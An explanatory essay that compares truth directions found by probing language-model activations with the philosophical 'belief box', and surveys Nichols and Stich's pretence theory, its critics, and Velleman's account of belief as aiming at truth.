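# Truth directions in language models as a belief box: can a model believe a claim without merely supposing it?

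## What are a belief box and a truth direction?

"Belief box" is philosophers' shorthand for whatever a person's beliefs have in common that sets them apart from that person's wishes, guesses and daydreams. Researchers have found that true and false sentences produce measurably different internal activity in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The direction of this difference is called a truth direction, and it can be much the same whether the sentences are about the locations of cities or the meanings of Spanish words. The two ideas come from separate literatures, but each describes one way of holding many different claims. Comparing them raises the question of whether a language model can take a claim to be true, as people do when they believe it, or only goes along with what a text says.

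### One content held in four ways

People explain one another's behaviour by citing beliefs, desires, hopes and fears, a practice philosophers call folk psychology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* gives the example of Mary, who walked to the refrigerator because she believed that there was orange juice in it and wanted to drink some. Philosophers, following Bertrand Russell, call such states propositional attitudes. Each pairs a content, the part after the word "that", with a way of holding it.

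People can take different attitudes to the same content, such as that a cup is full. A man who has just watched someone pour the tea believes it. A waiter supposes it when he works out how much would spill if he carried the cup upstairs. A novelist imagines it, and a child at a toy tea party pretends it. *A Cognitive Theory of Pretense*, by the philosophers Nichols and Stich, describes toy tea parties run by the psychologist Alan Leslie. Each two-year-old "filled" two toy cups, and the experimenter turned one over, shook it and put it back. When asked to point to the empty cup, the children chose that one, although both had been empty throughout. They were reasoning correctly within the pretence, but someone who wrote down only the contents of their thoughts would conclude that they were wrong about the cups.

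Truth does not distinguish the believer from the others. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* gives the standard view that a belief is true if and only if the state of affairs it is about obtains. But if the cup is full, the waiter's supposition that it is full also has a true content, even if he has no opinion on the matter.

We need the distinction between believing and supposing to explain what people do. A woman who believes that her house is on fire leaves, while one who supposes that it is in order to plan an escape route stays in her chair and thinks about the back stairs. Both may conclude that the hall will fill with smoke and the front door will be no use, and both want to live. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science states the rule that folk psychology relies on here: someone who wants a result and believes that a certain act will bring it about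 will perform that act, all else equal. The rule is false if "believes" is replaced with "supposes".

### A box that is not a place

The belief box is part of a theory of attitudes such as belief and desire. Jerry Fodor, who revived the idea of a language of thought in the 1970s, held that to believe something is to stand in a certain relation to a mental representation, an item in the mind that has a meaning much as a sentence does. To desire the same thing is to stand in a different relation to a representation with the same meaning. Defenders of the theory usually describe each relation as a functional role, which covers what causes the state, how it affects reasoning, and how it combines with other states to produce action. Psychology has to discover the details, and until it does, writers follow Stephen Schiffer (1981) in using "belief box" as a name for whatever role beliefs turn out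 to play. To believe that whales are mammals is to have a representation with that meaning in one's belief box.

When Nichols and Stich draw a box, they mean that the states in it share an important cluster of causal properties that other states lack. The states need not sit together in the brain, and they may differ from one another in systematic ways. (Their own theory adds a Possible World Box, for what a person pretends or supposes.) Whether a language model has a belief box likewise depends on what its representations of truth do, not on whether they are all in one place.

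Fodor's theory doesn't fit every belief. Most people believe there are no elephants on Jupiter, but hardly anyone had stored a representation with that meaning before the question came up. Fodor therefore restricted the theory to core cases, in which the attitude plays a causal role in someone's thinking. Daniel Dennett raised a harder objection. A programmer had said that a rival's chess program thinks it should get its queen out early. The remark was useful, since an opponent could count on chasing that queen around the board, yet no part of the program represented that idea. Fodor answered by distinguishing the representations a system manipulates from the rules by which it manipulates them. The chess program represents positions on the board, and its habit of bringing the queen out early comes from the rules it applies to them.

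That answer defends the theory but doesn't show that every belief needs an inner representation, which many philosophers deny. On their accounts, a model might count as believing things because of how it behaves overall, even if nothing inside it resembles a belief box. Searching for a belief box therefore tests one particular and fairly demanding account of belief.

### Reading truth off a model's activations

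There is still a practical reason to look inside a model. We can find out which of two claims a person thinks more likely by offering a choice between a dollar if the first is true and a dollar if the second is. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that a language model cannot collect the dollar, and that nobody knows whether it would care. But researchers who have a model's files can inspect every number it computes, which no one can do with a brain.

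The model's software cuts a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a series of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a small neural network transforms each token's list separately. The model uses the last token's list at the last layer to compute how probable every possible next token is. After "New Orleans is in", a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each of its activations has 4,096 numbers.

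A probe is a separate, much simpler program that receives an activation, but not the sentence that produced it, and predicts something about that sentence. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to judging from a brain scan alone whether a person thinks a claim is true. To build a probe for truth, researchers run the model on many sentences known to be true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and versions that name the wrong country. They usually record the activation at the final full stop, where the model can draw on the whole sentence. They adjust the probe until it separates the true sentences from the false ones, then test it on sentences they didn't use to adjust it.

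To picture the "direction", suppose each activation has only two numbers, so that every sentence is a dot on a sheet of paper. Suppose also that the true sentences gather towards the top right and the false ones towards the bottom left. An arrow from the false group to the true group is a truth direction, and the probe classifies a new sentence by how far along the arrow its dot falls. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but the same idea applies. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) defines the truth direction at a layer as the direction that a simple probe learns there.

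A probe can learn any feature that separates its true training sentences from its false ones, and that feature may not be truth. Because researchers need uncontroversial facts, their true sentences also tend to be ones that most Westerners believe or that anyone can check online. Some early probes had a more basic problem with negation. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a set of probes that scored above 80 per cent on common facts but only 40 to 60 per cent when the test included negated sentences, such as "Penguins cannot fly".

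Later probes have done better, and wording alone does not explain their success. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports a check on truth directions that Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark published in 2023. The check uses a classifier that is given only the words of each sentence, with no information from the model. After training on plain and negated statements about cities, this classifier scored 0.50 on negated statements about Spanish–English translation, no better than guessing. Marks and Tegmark's probes had scored 0.96 and 0.99 on the same transfer, in two sizes of Meta's Llama 2. So the probes were using something that the model had computed. A comparison with wording cannot show whether that was truth or a property that closely tracks truth, such as being widely accepted.

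### What the comparison promises and where it may fail

Belief is a single attitude that people take to contents on every subject. If a model marked true sentences about cities in one way and true sentences about animals in an unrelated way, nothing in it would correspond to that attitude. A direction that sorts sentences by truth on every subject would be a much better candidate, so Herrmann and Levinstein make uniformity across subjects one of their requirements for a belief-like representation, which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) explicitly compare truth directions to belief in *Truth-value judgment in language models*. They think such directions suggest that the model represents sentences as more or less likely to be true, which resembles "a kind of occurrent belief", meaning a belief that is active at the moment rather than stored.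 An activation exists only while the model is processing text, so a truth direction is a candidate for Fodor's core cases but tells us little about what a model believes about Jupiter when it isn't processing text about Jupiter.

Some of the evidence for uniformity is impressive. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, collected true and false statements of five types: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, ethical and fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" counted as true). In a large Llama model, a probe trained on any one type worked well on the other four.

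That sentence helps the comparison but also exposes its weak point. Nobody who knows Tolkien's novel believes that Frodo existed, yet the sentence falls on the same side as the boiling point of water. Two explanations fit this result equally well. The first is that readers take the sentence to carry a silent "in the story", so that it states an ordinary fact about a book, which people do believe. This is a good explanation, and it keeps the result from counting against the belief box. The second is that the direction marks whatever holds in the world the text has set up, whether that is the actual world, Middle-earth or a situation stipulated for the sake of argument. Herrmann and Levinstein warn of this possibility. Being true at a particular possible world is as logically orderly as truth itself (if "the cup is full" has this property, "the cup is not full" lacks it), so a test for consistency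 cannot tell the two apart.

If the direction marks what is true according to the text at hand, it doesn't separate believing a claim from supposing it, which is what the belief box was meant to do. It would register "the house is on fire" in the same way for a woman who believes it and leaves as for a woman who only supposes it to plan her escape. Schouten and colleagues found that their probes' readings do depend on context. For example, a probe's rating of the claim that some children are wet can change when the text first describes a picture of them playing in water. A person who trusted the description would change her mind too, so a more revealing test would use a premise that the text presents only as a supposition.

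### Describing a belief and having one

Language models can keep track of who thinks what. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) tests this with a story in which Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees Anna but not Ben. The model has to complete the sentence "Carol thinks the cup is". Three models with about 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) reliably gave the colour Carol had seen, whichever painter came first, but three models with about 3 billion did not. In another task, models read that Anna believes the cup is blue but that it is really red. Capable models answer "blue" when asked what Anna believes and "red" when asked what colour the cup is.

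This is skill at attributing beliefs, which is separate from whether the model's own states divide into beliefs and suppositions. Steele and colleagues explicitly take no position on whether the states they study count as beliefs. The cup in their example does not exist, and "In reality it is red" is one more stipulation in a made-up text. A model that answers "red" has correctly reported what is real according to the text, but it may do so without believing anything about an actual cup, as a reader does with a puzzle in a magazine.

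Children can keep belief and pretence separate before they can give an account of false belief. According to Nichols and Stich, children pretend, and seem to understand other people's pretending, about two years before they pass the standard tests of whether they understand that someone can hold a false belief. In an experiment by Alison Gopnik and Virginia Slaughter, three- and four-year-olds remembered what they had earlier pretended, but most of the three-year-olds could not report the false beliefs they had earlier held. The reverse also seems possible. A simple database with one column for people and another for their opinions could answer questions about Anna's opinions without having any of its own.

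Some critics think that language models are by nature in the same position as the database, since all they fundamentally do is predict the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what training rewards with how the trained system earns the reward. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, and tracking the truth, at least on some subjects, helped them do so. A model might likewise come to track truth because doing so improves its predictions. The reply shows only that this is possible, but that is enough to make it worth checking whether models do track truth.

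The same distinction makes it harder to infer a model's beliefs from a probe. A text may describe people with their own views, and a probe that seems to detect what the model takes to be true may instead detect what one of those people would think. Schouten and colleagues kept named individuals out of their sentences for this reason. They also describe work by Zhu and colleagues (2024), who gave models short stories in which the main character might be mistaken. Simple probes on the models' activations could recover whether a claim was true from the character's point of view and, separately, whether it was true from an all-knowing narrator's. Both are views of what happens in a story, though the narrator's is more tempting to attribute to the model.

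## How does Nichols and Stich's theory keep pretending apart from believing?

A child at Alan Leslie's toy tea party knows that both cups are empty, and also which one is "full" in the game. Two-year-olds manage this easily. All ten in Leslie's experiment pointed to the right cup, as Langland-Hassan notes in *Pretense, Imagination, and Belief*. If a child added "this cup is full" to her beliefs, she would contradict what she can see, and she might conclude that full cups can look empty. Leslie asked in 1987 why this doesn't happen. Nichols and Stich answered with a theory of the mind's parts in their 2000 paper and again in their 2003 book *Mindreading*.

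### The parts and what passes between them

The theory starts from a model of the mind that was already common in philosophy and cognitive science. In this model, a Belief Box holds beliefs, which come from perception or are inferred from other beliefs. A Desire Box holds desires. Some, such as thirst, arise from the state of the body, and others arise as means to other ends. A process of practical reasoning works out those means, chooses which desires to act on, and passes the decision to the systems that control movement.

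Nichols and Stich add three parts to this. One is the Possible World Box, a workspace in which the mind builds a temporary description of what the world would be like if some assumption were true. The person need not believe the assumption or want it to be true. The assumption can even be impossible, such as that there is a greatest prime number.

The UpDater revises a set of representations when a new one conflicts with it. For example, Nichols believes that his baby is asleep with her teddy bear beside her, and then he hears the bear hit the floor and the baby giggle. He has to give up a few beliefs and keep the rest. Explaining how the mind picks the right beliefs to give up is what cognitive scientists call the frame problem, and Nichols and Stich don't claim to solve it. They argue only that some mechanism must do this, because people constantly revise their beliefs, and that pretence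 can use the same mechanism.

The Script Elaborator supplies details that neither the premise nor the person's knowledge settles, such as what a pretend diner orders.

Information passes in both directions between the Belief Box and the Possible World Box. All of a person's beliefs are available to the pretence, except those that the UpDater has altered or removed because they conflict with it. (In a footnote Nichols and Stich allow that perhaps only the relevant beliefs are available.) In the other direction, the person gains only conditional beliefs from the pretence, of the form "if this were so, that would be so". Older children and adults also form beliefs about their own activity. When Nichols and Stich interrupted a student who was "baking a cake", the student reported pretending to stir the egg, flour and milk. So a child can believe that the cup would be full if the tea party were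 real, and can remember afterwards that she pretended it was full, without ever believing that it was full, because the pretended content enters her Belief Box only with an "if" or a "we pretended that" attached.

### The tea party, step by step

On this theory, the two boxes would change as follows during Leslie's game. The table leaves out everything that doesn't bear on the cups.

| What happens | Belief Box | Possible World Box |
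|---|---|---|
| The child agrees to play | Both cups are empty. Liquid spills from an upturned cup. | We are having a tea party. Liquid spills from an upturned cup. |
| She "fills" both cups | Both cups are empty. | Both cups are full. |
| The experimenter turns the green cup over and puts it back | Both cups are empty. | The green cup is empty. The other cup is full. |
| He asks her to point to the "empty" cup | Both cups are empty. If this were a real tea party, the green cup would be empty and the other one full. | The green cup is empty. The other cup is full. |

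The opening premise, that they are having a tea party, is not enough for anyone to infer what happens to tea in an upturned cup. The child also needs her ordinary knowledge of liquids, so her beliefs have to be available inside the pretence. But if these included "both cups are empty", the Possible World Box would contain a contradiction once she had "filled" the cups, and her inferences would become chaotic. The UpDater keeps that belief out by treating the pretend premise as it would treat a newly learned fact. It changes only what enters the pretence, so she still believes the cups are empty.

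When the experimenter turns the green cup upside down, the child's inference mechanism works as it would with real tea. It combines the full cup, the overturning and the fact about liquids, and derives that the green cup is empty. She then has the conditional belief she needs to answer.

The Script Elaborator contributes little to the tea party but more to some adult pretence. Nichols and Stich found few examples of adult pretence in the psychological literature, so they asked ten college students to act out scenes, including visits to restaurants. Much of what the students did followed from the premise and common knowledge. A "cashier" who took twenty dollars for an order costing $4.85 gave back $15.15, and everyone in the fast-food scene ordered before paying and paid before eating. But the premise and common knowledge don't explain why one "waiter", when a diner wanted a sharper knife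 for his lamb chops, brought him a two-handed Japanese sword and later pretended to behead the diner's companion with it. Nichols and Stich attribute such inventions to the Script Elaborator and admit that they have no detailed account of how it works. Langland-Hassan fairly objects that the name is little more than a placeholder for an explanation.

Nichols and Stich collected these scenes as examples for a theory to explain. They ran no statistical analysis, and the scenes do not test their theory against its rivals.

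### One code, two roles

By the end of the tea party the child both believes and pretends that the green cup is empty, so the difference between the two attitudes can't be in their content. Nichols and Stich make this point against one reading of the psychologist Josef Perner's suggestion that pretend representations describe the world as it might be.

Nichols and Stich favour the view that pretence and belief share a single code, so they doubt that the two differ in format either. "Hamlet is the Prince of Denmark" in the Possible World Box has the same logical form as "Charles is the Prince of Wales" in the Belief Box, and the two get their meanings in the same way. This helps explain how the mind can combine a pretend premise with ordinary knowledge. If pretence had its own code, the mind would have to translate between the two codes before the child could work out anything about the cups.

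Props complicate this slightly. Students who were using a banana as a telephone denied that they were pretending you could sometimes peel a telephone. That should have followed if they had been thinking "this banana is a telephone". Nichols and Stich suggest that the thought is "this is a telephone", where "this" refers to the banana without describing it. People have ordinary beliefs of the same form, such as "this is bigger than that".

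The remaining difference between believing and pretending is their functional role. A man's belief that there is a burglar in the basement comes from evidence, such as a noise, and combines with his wish not to be hurt to make him call the police. If he is only pretending, the same representation comes from a decision to play, and it leads to beliefs about what would happen if there were a burglar.

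Robert Gordon and John Barker proposed that a pretender adds the premise to his existing store of beliefs. As Nichols and Stich read them, this means that the man would really believe in the burglar, even after the game. Gordon and Barker could reply that pretend premises carry a special mark, which stops the mind from treating them as beliefs outside the game. Nichols and Stich would accept this repair, because it amounts to putting pretend premises in a separate box. A mark does that only if it changes how the mind uses the representations that carry it.

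The UpDater may not treat beliefs and pretences alike, even though it works on both. In an experiment by the psychologist Ziva Kunda, heavy caffeine users were much less likely than light users to believe evidence that caffeine was bad for them. Nichols and Stich think that wishing a claim were false, as the heavy users presumably did, might distort the UpDater's work on beliefs more than its work on pretences. This would surprise philosophers who identify belief by its regulation for truth, but Nichols and Stich only suggest investigating it.

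### A real desire to act the part

A person can fill the Possible World Box while sitting still, and Nichols and Stich regard this part of their theory as an account of imagining. To explain pretend behaviour, they add an ordinary desire. Someone who pretends to be a train wants to behave somewhat like a train, and her conditional beliefs give her the details, so she shuffles about saying "chugga chugga". The desire and the beliefs are both real, and they produce action in the usual way.

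In Nichols and Stich's theory, a pretender acts on a real desire to resemble something, rather than on a pretend desire that matches the pretend premise. If a child making mud pies had an imaginary desire to eat one, and that desire worked as real desires do, she would eat the mud. Pretend desires also can't explain how students pretended to be a dead cat, since a dead cat has no desires to imagine. One student held her arms up stiffly to suggest rigor mortis. A real desire to resemble something avoids both problems, because the pretender's other desires limit how far the resemblance goes. When a student had to pretend that she had heard a suspicious noise in the basement, she touched the digits 911 on a telephone without pressing them, because she didn't want the police to come.

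The theory can explain the two women from the previous section, who both had the thought that the house was on fire. The woman who only supposes it comes to believe that if the house were on fire, the hall would fill with smoke. Together with her wish to live, that belief gives her a reason to plan a route down the back stairs, but no reason to leave her chair.

### Where quarantine gives way

In *On the relation between pretense and belief*, Gendler (2003) says that quarantining is present to the extent that players expect events in the game to have effects only within the game, so quarantining is a matter of degree. For example, a child who "spills" pretend tea doesn't expect a wet table.

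It seems to hold best for belief. When Nichols and Stich asked their students whether they had ever mistakenly thought they were really in a restaurant, all of them said no. These were adults reporting on themselves, but a different answer would have been surprising.

However, pretending can arouse emotion even without belief. Nichols and Stich quote a conversation in which Val, aged four, proposes pretending that a monster is coming, and Abe, also four, refuses because it is "too scary". Abe seems to expect that the pretence will frighten him even if he doesn't think a monster might come. Adults are much the same, and psychologists often ask people to imagine something in order to produce an emotion in the laboratory. David Buss and colleagues found in 1992 that men's heart rates rose significantly when they imagined their partners having sex with someone else.

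Nichols and Stich can explain how imagining something can affect emotion. If pretence and belief share a code, the systems that produce emotion can respond to both, as the inference mechanism does. But Nichols and Stich can't say when this will happen, and they don't know whether imagining something always affects emotion or whether the effect always resembles that of believing the same thing.

In their theory, the Possible World Box has separate connections to action, memory and emotion, so quarantine can fail at one without failing at the others. The men in Buss's study reacted strongly to an imagined betrayal, but this isn't evidence that any of them came to believe it had happened.

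### Does a pretender need the idea of pretending?

Half of Leslie's answer to the problem of quarantine is the same as Nichols and Stich's. He proposed that the mind copies an ordinary representation and "decouples" the copy, meaning that it loses its normal causes and effects. He wrote decoupled representations in quotation marks. Nichols and Stich, who acknowledge their debt to him, regard his quotation marks and their Possible World Box as two notations for the same idea.

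Nichols and Stich reject Leslie's other claim, that a decoupled representation is always part of a larger one that names a person and the attitude of pretending, such as I PRETEND "this empty cup contains tea". If Leslie were right, a child could not pretend without a concept of pretending.

The best argument for this comes from how early children understand other people's pretend games. In one task, an experimenter "fills" two empty cups with water and "drinks" from one of them. A child who is then offered a drink has to choose the cup that still has "water" in it. Friedman and Leslie (2007), in *The conceptual underpinnings of pretense*, cite studies in which children as young as 15 or 16 months passed very simple tests of this kind, about as early as children begin to pretend themselves. They argue that recognising a thing, such as a dog, takes a concept of it, even though being that thing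 doesn't. If pretending and recognising pretence both depend on a single innate concept, that would explain why the two appear together.

Nichols and Stich reply that nobody thinks wanting works like this. A young child can want a drink and reach for it without having the concept of wanting. If pretending required the thought "I pretend", by the same reasoning believing would require the thought "I believe". They also ask where the larger representation would be. In the Belief Box it wouldn't move the child to act, and in the Desire Box it wouldn't tell the child what to do.

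Nichols and Stich had more trouble explaining how children recognise pretence in others. They suggested that a child who sees her mother talking into a banana need only notice that this behaviour would make sense if the banana were a telephone. Friedman and Leslie showed that this account is both too broad and too narrow. Drawing with charcoal would make sense if the charcoal were a crayon, yet children don't take it for pretence. A girl who pushes a pencil along a table and says "vroom" is pretending that it is a car, but nobody treats a real car that way.

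*The pretense debate* (Stich and Tarzia, 2015) concedes both points, a significant retreat given that Stich developed the theory with Nichols. Its new account treats pretence as a game. It first describes a different game, in which a player watches a video clip and imitates it with whatever objects are in the room. An onlooker who can see the screen can tell what the player is doing without thinking about her mind. In pretence, the Possible World Box takes the place of the screen. An onlooker has no access to the pretender's box, so she tries out premises in her own until the events it describes resemble what she sees. Winks, exaggerated gestures and odd tones of voice alert her that a game is going on. Someone drawing with charcoal gives no such signals, so the child has no reason to look for a premise. And the girl's pencil is enough like a noisy car going by, even if she isn't behaving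 like a driver.

They also argue that Leslie's theory doesn't explain pretend behavior, as it is meant to. A mother who picks up a banana could talk into it, point it and say "bang", or push it along the table saying "zoom". The theory has to explain how she knows which of these to do if the banana is meant to be a telephone. Friedman and Leslie describe the thought "I pretend" as a high-level command to the system that plans actions, but that system still needs information about what people do with telephones. This information can hardly come from the concept of pretending, because Friedman and Leslie insist that a child can have the concept while knowing very little about pretending. A study by Angeline Lillard supports them on this point. Most four-year-olds in the study judged that a toy troll who hopped was pretending to be a kangaroo, although the experimenter had told them that he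 didn't know what a kangaroo was. Stich and Tarzia call the assumption that merely having a concept can explain a complicated ability "concept magic".

Stich and Tarzia claim only that Leslie's theory is incomplete as it stands, and they accept that its defenders might complete it. Their own theory has a similar gap, because they say little about how a toddler finds the right premise among so many. A yawn and a loud "I'm so sleepy!" suggest an obvious premise to try, but many games begin with fewer clues.

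The dispute barely affects the theory of quarantine, since both sides separate pretence from belief by functional role. They disagree about whether a pretender must also represent her own attitude. If Nichols and Stich are right that she needn't, a creature could keep what it supposes separate from what it believes without knowing that it does either.

### Could beliefs and desires do it all?

Langland-Hassan thinks that there is no Possible World Box. He points out that Nichols and Stich already give the pretender a real desire to play and a set of conditional beliefs, and that these are what produce her behaviour. His "single attitude" theory keeps them and drops the box. On his account, the child's thoughts at the tea party run roughly like this:

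1. The experimenter sets out cups with knowing looks and exaggerated movements. The child recognises a game in which people act as if they were at a tea party, and she wants to play.
2. She sees him act as if he is pouring tea. She infers that if he had poured tea into both cups, both would be full, so she should act as if they are.
3. She sees him turn the green cup over. She knows that liquid spills from upturned cups, so she infers that if he had filled both and upturned the green one, the green one would now be empty and the other full.
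4. He asks which cup is empty. She still wants to play, so she points to the green one.

Each step uses only perception, ordinary belief and ordinary desire. The child thinks "the other cup is full" only as part of a longer thought that she really believes, so she has nothing to quarantine. Langland-Hassan compares this with insinuation. When Bob insinuates that the governor is a crook, nobody concludes that Bob's mind has an insinuation box containing that claim.

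His main argument is that a special box for suppositions is "either needless or useless". Someone might want to know what would happen if the Chicago Cubs won the World Series. If she already has general beliefs about winning teams, for example that their cities hold parades for them, she can apply these directly to the Cubs. If she has no relevant beliefs, putting "the Cubs win" into the box won't produce any.

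The argument works best where one generalisation gives the answer. In a longer game, the child has to build on what has already happened. Langland-Hassan says that the child remembers facts such as "we are acting as if the cups are full" and uses the relevant ones. Nichols and Stich could reply that a mind which keeps a list of such claims, and draws inferences within it without confusing them with the facts, in effect has a Possible World Box. They said much the same about Gordon and Barker's theory once it had special marks. Langland-Hassan can answer that the child believes everything on the list. She and the experimenter really are acting as if the cups are full, and she can use that fact like any other.

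Both theories predict that she will point to the green cup, so the tea party can't show which is right. Evidence about emotion or autism might, but Langland-Hassan says he has set both aside. If a man who imagines that his partner is unfaithful only has a belief about what would happen if she were, it isn't obvious why his heart should race, although a climber may be terrified by the belief that he will die if he slips. Leslie and his colleagues found that autistic children tend to have difficulty with both pretend play and tests of understanding false belief. Nichols and Stich think both difficulties could come from an impairment in whatever puts representations into the Possible World Box. Stich and Tarzia expect the single attitude theory to struggle with these findings, but they leave the argument for another occasion.

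### Whether supposing and imagining share a box

Nichols and Stich attribute supposing and imagining to the same mechanism, the Possible World Box. They suspect that it evolved for tasks such as planning and hypothetical reasoning, and that pretence makes use of it. The philosopher Gregory Currie had proposed that imagination serves to try out possible courses of action. Nichols and Stich find this too narrow, because a person might also use the mechanism to work out what heavy rain would do to his house, which is ordinary supposition and involves neither a game nor a plan of action.

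Langland-Hassan remarks that "supposition" would be as good a name as "imagination" for the attitude Nichols and Stich describe, since nothing in their theory requires mental images. He also groups supposing with imagining, but puts both in the Belief Box. He thinks imagining is a particularly rich form of hypothetical reasoning, and that both consist of beliefs about what would happen. Leslie's theory is harder to apply to supposition, because he designed it for pretence, and a person who assumes something for the sake of argument isn't pretending.

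Supposing and imagining may not be quite the same. A man who supposes that there is a burglar downstairs, in order to check his insurance policy, will probably stay calm, but he may not if he imagines footsteps on the stairs. Nichols and Stich leave open whether the Possible World Box affects the emotions in every use. If it does so only in some, imagining and supposing would have somewhat different roles. Their diagrams can show this, since they use boxes within boxes to mark differences among states that otherwise belong together.

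## Is regulation by truth what separates belief from supposition?

Nichols and Stich distinguish belief from pretence by functional role, which covers a state's causes and effects. The philosopher David Velleman argued in "On the Aim of Belief" (2000) that a state's effects can't separate the two, because someone who supposes or imagines something is disposed to act on it much as a believer is. On his view, the difference must lie in how someone adopts the attitude and what would make them give it up.

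### From Williams's phrase to Velleman's definition

The slogan that belief "aims at truth" comes from Bernard Williams's essay "Deciding to Believe" (1973). As Glüer and Wikforss explain in *Aiming at Truth* (2013), Williams used it for several connections between belief and truth. We assess beliefs as true or false, to believe something is to believe that it is true, and someone who recognises that their belief is false thereby abandons it. Williams thought this explained why nobody can believe at will. If a person could acquire a belief just by deciding to, they could acquire it whether or not it was true, and then they could hardly regard it as a belief. The word "aim" also allows for failure. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief* points out that a false belief is still a belief, whereas nobody can know something false.

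Velleman wanted to find the connection with truth that belongs to belief alone. A seminar handout, *Truth as the Constitutive Aim of Belief* (2011), reconstructs his reasoning, which goes roughly as follows:

1. To believe a claim is to believe it true. But to wish for something is to wish it true, and hoping and desiring are the same, so this doesn't set belief apart.
2. A believer treats the claim as true already, while someone with a desire treats it as something to bring about. This separates belief from desire. It doesn't separate belief from supposing or imagining, which also treat their contents as true. Velleman calls the attitude they all share "acceptance".
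3. To accept a claim is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires and wishes if the claim were true.
4. People act in this way on what they imagine as well as on what they believe.
5. Belief and imagining therefore don't differ in what they dispose people to do, and something else must distinguish them.
6. The best candidate is the purpose of the acceptance. People assume a claim for the sake of argument and imagine it regardless of whether it is true. To believe it is to accept it with the aim of accepting it only if it is true.

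### Does imagining move people as belief does?

Velleman's main evidence for the fourth step is a child pretending to be an elephant. She imagines that a chair is a pail of water, wishes for a drink, and reaches towards it with the arm that serves as her trunk. Nichols and Stich would say that she wants to behave like an elephant and has beliefs about how elephants drink. Velleman finds this explanation "depressingly unchildlike", because it makes her a small adult putting on a performance. He also thinks it can't explain how children invent new ways of pretending, or why they pretend better than adults although they are worse at telling fact from fiction. He takes another example from Hume, in which a man hanging high up in a metal cage knows that it is secure but imagines falling and clings to the bars.

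An obvious objection is that adults who imagine a bear on the table don't run for the door. Velleman replied that they also believe there is no bear, and that this belief counteracts what they imagine. He added that people learn as they grow up to hold back from acting on what they imagine. Glüer and Wikforss answer that it is no accident that imagining comes with a contrary belief. The child knows that the chair is a chair, so she doesn't expect it to contain anything wet. Someone who imagines being an eagle, and would like to fly, feels no urge to jump off a cliff. Children of about fifteen months who use a piece of cloth as a pillow show that they know it is only a cloth, so they don't seem to learn to separate imagination from belief later by suppressing urges to act.

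Van Leeuwen argues in *The Motivational Role of Belief* that people's beliefs determine whether and when they act on what they imagine, so belief and imagination differ in motivational role. O'Brien, in *Imagination and the motivational view of belief*, thinks "behaving as if it were true" is too loose a description to pick out a single role.

These objections seem right about the elephant, but the man in the cage is harder to explain away, since he has a real desire not to fall and acts on it. The objections remove Velleman's reason for thinking that only regulation for truth could separate belief from imagining, but they don't show that he was wrong about such regulation.

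### Who or what has the aim?

Taken literally, an aim belongs to a person. A traveller who looks up a train time, for example, intends to accept that the train leaves at nine only if it does. But most beliefs come from perception without any such intention, and small children have beliefs although they probably lack the concept of belief. Velleman therefore allowed the aim to belong to a system within the person, which natural selection or education designed to follow the truth by forming, revising and discarding beliefs in response to evidence.

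On this version, a belief depends on the history of the mechanism behind it, which has odd results. Donald Davidson imagined a "swampman", a creature that behaves exactly like a person but has a cognitive system that nothing designed. It would therefore have no beliefs. Glüer and Wikforss also ask what would follow if our own systems had evolved for practical success and not for truth. Velleman thought this extremely improbable, because we can observe that a belief becomes unsettled as soon as we notice a gap between it and the truth. Glüer and Wikforss accept the observation, but reply that how beliefs behave doesn't show what they were designed for. Their reply is persuasive. If we learned that evolution had favoured belief for some other reason, we would not conclude that nobody had ever believed anything.

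One can also read the slogan as stating a norm, that a belief is correct if and only if it is true. A standard of correctness is different from an aim. In *Does belief have an aim?*, Owens (2003) gives the example of lying. A false assertion is incorrect, yet a liar makes a genuine assertion with the purpose of saying something false. Likewise, truth might be the standard of correctness for a belief even when neither the believer nor any part of her is trying to reach it.

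Shah and Velleman (2005) argue in *Doxastic Deliberation* that to think of an attitude as a belief is to think of it as an acceptance regulated for truth, at least to some extent, and to hold it to the standard of being correct only if true. Velleman had earlier tried to derive the standard from the regulation, but Shah persuaded him that how an attitude ought to turn out doesn't follow from how a mechanism happens to control it. Their claim is about the concept of belief, so it doesn't require believers to know the standard. They think that toddlers and animals have beliefs without being able to think of them as beliefs.

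### Why asking what to believe means asking what is true

Shah and Velleman base their case for the norm on what they call transparency. When a president announces that Iraq is harbouring weapons of mass destruction, a listener may ask herself, "Should I believe that?" She can answer only by asking whether Iraq has the weapons. But she can decide to suppose that it has them, perhaps to work out what an inspector should look for, without settling whether it does.

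Shah's objection, the teleologist's dilemma, is that regulation for truth doesn't adequately explain why a person deciding what to believe can't give weight to her own interests. (A teleologist here is someone who explains belief by its aim.) If a belief needs only to respond somewhat to evidence, she should be able to give her interests some weight too. If a belief has to respond to nothing except evidence, that explains why she can't, but then beliefs that are partly due to wishful thinking would not be beliefs. On Shah and Velleman's account, the concept of belief carries a strict standard, but people have to apply it only when they use the concept, as they do when they ask themselves what to believe. Wishes can influence a person's beliefs at other times, and even during deliberation if she doesn't notice.

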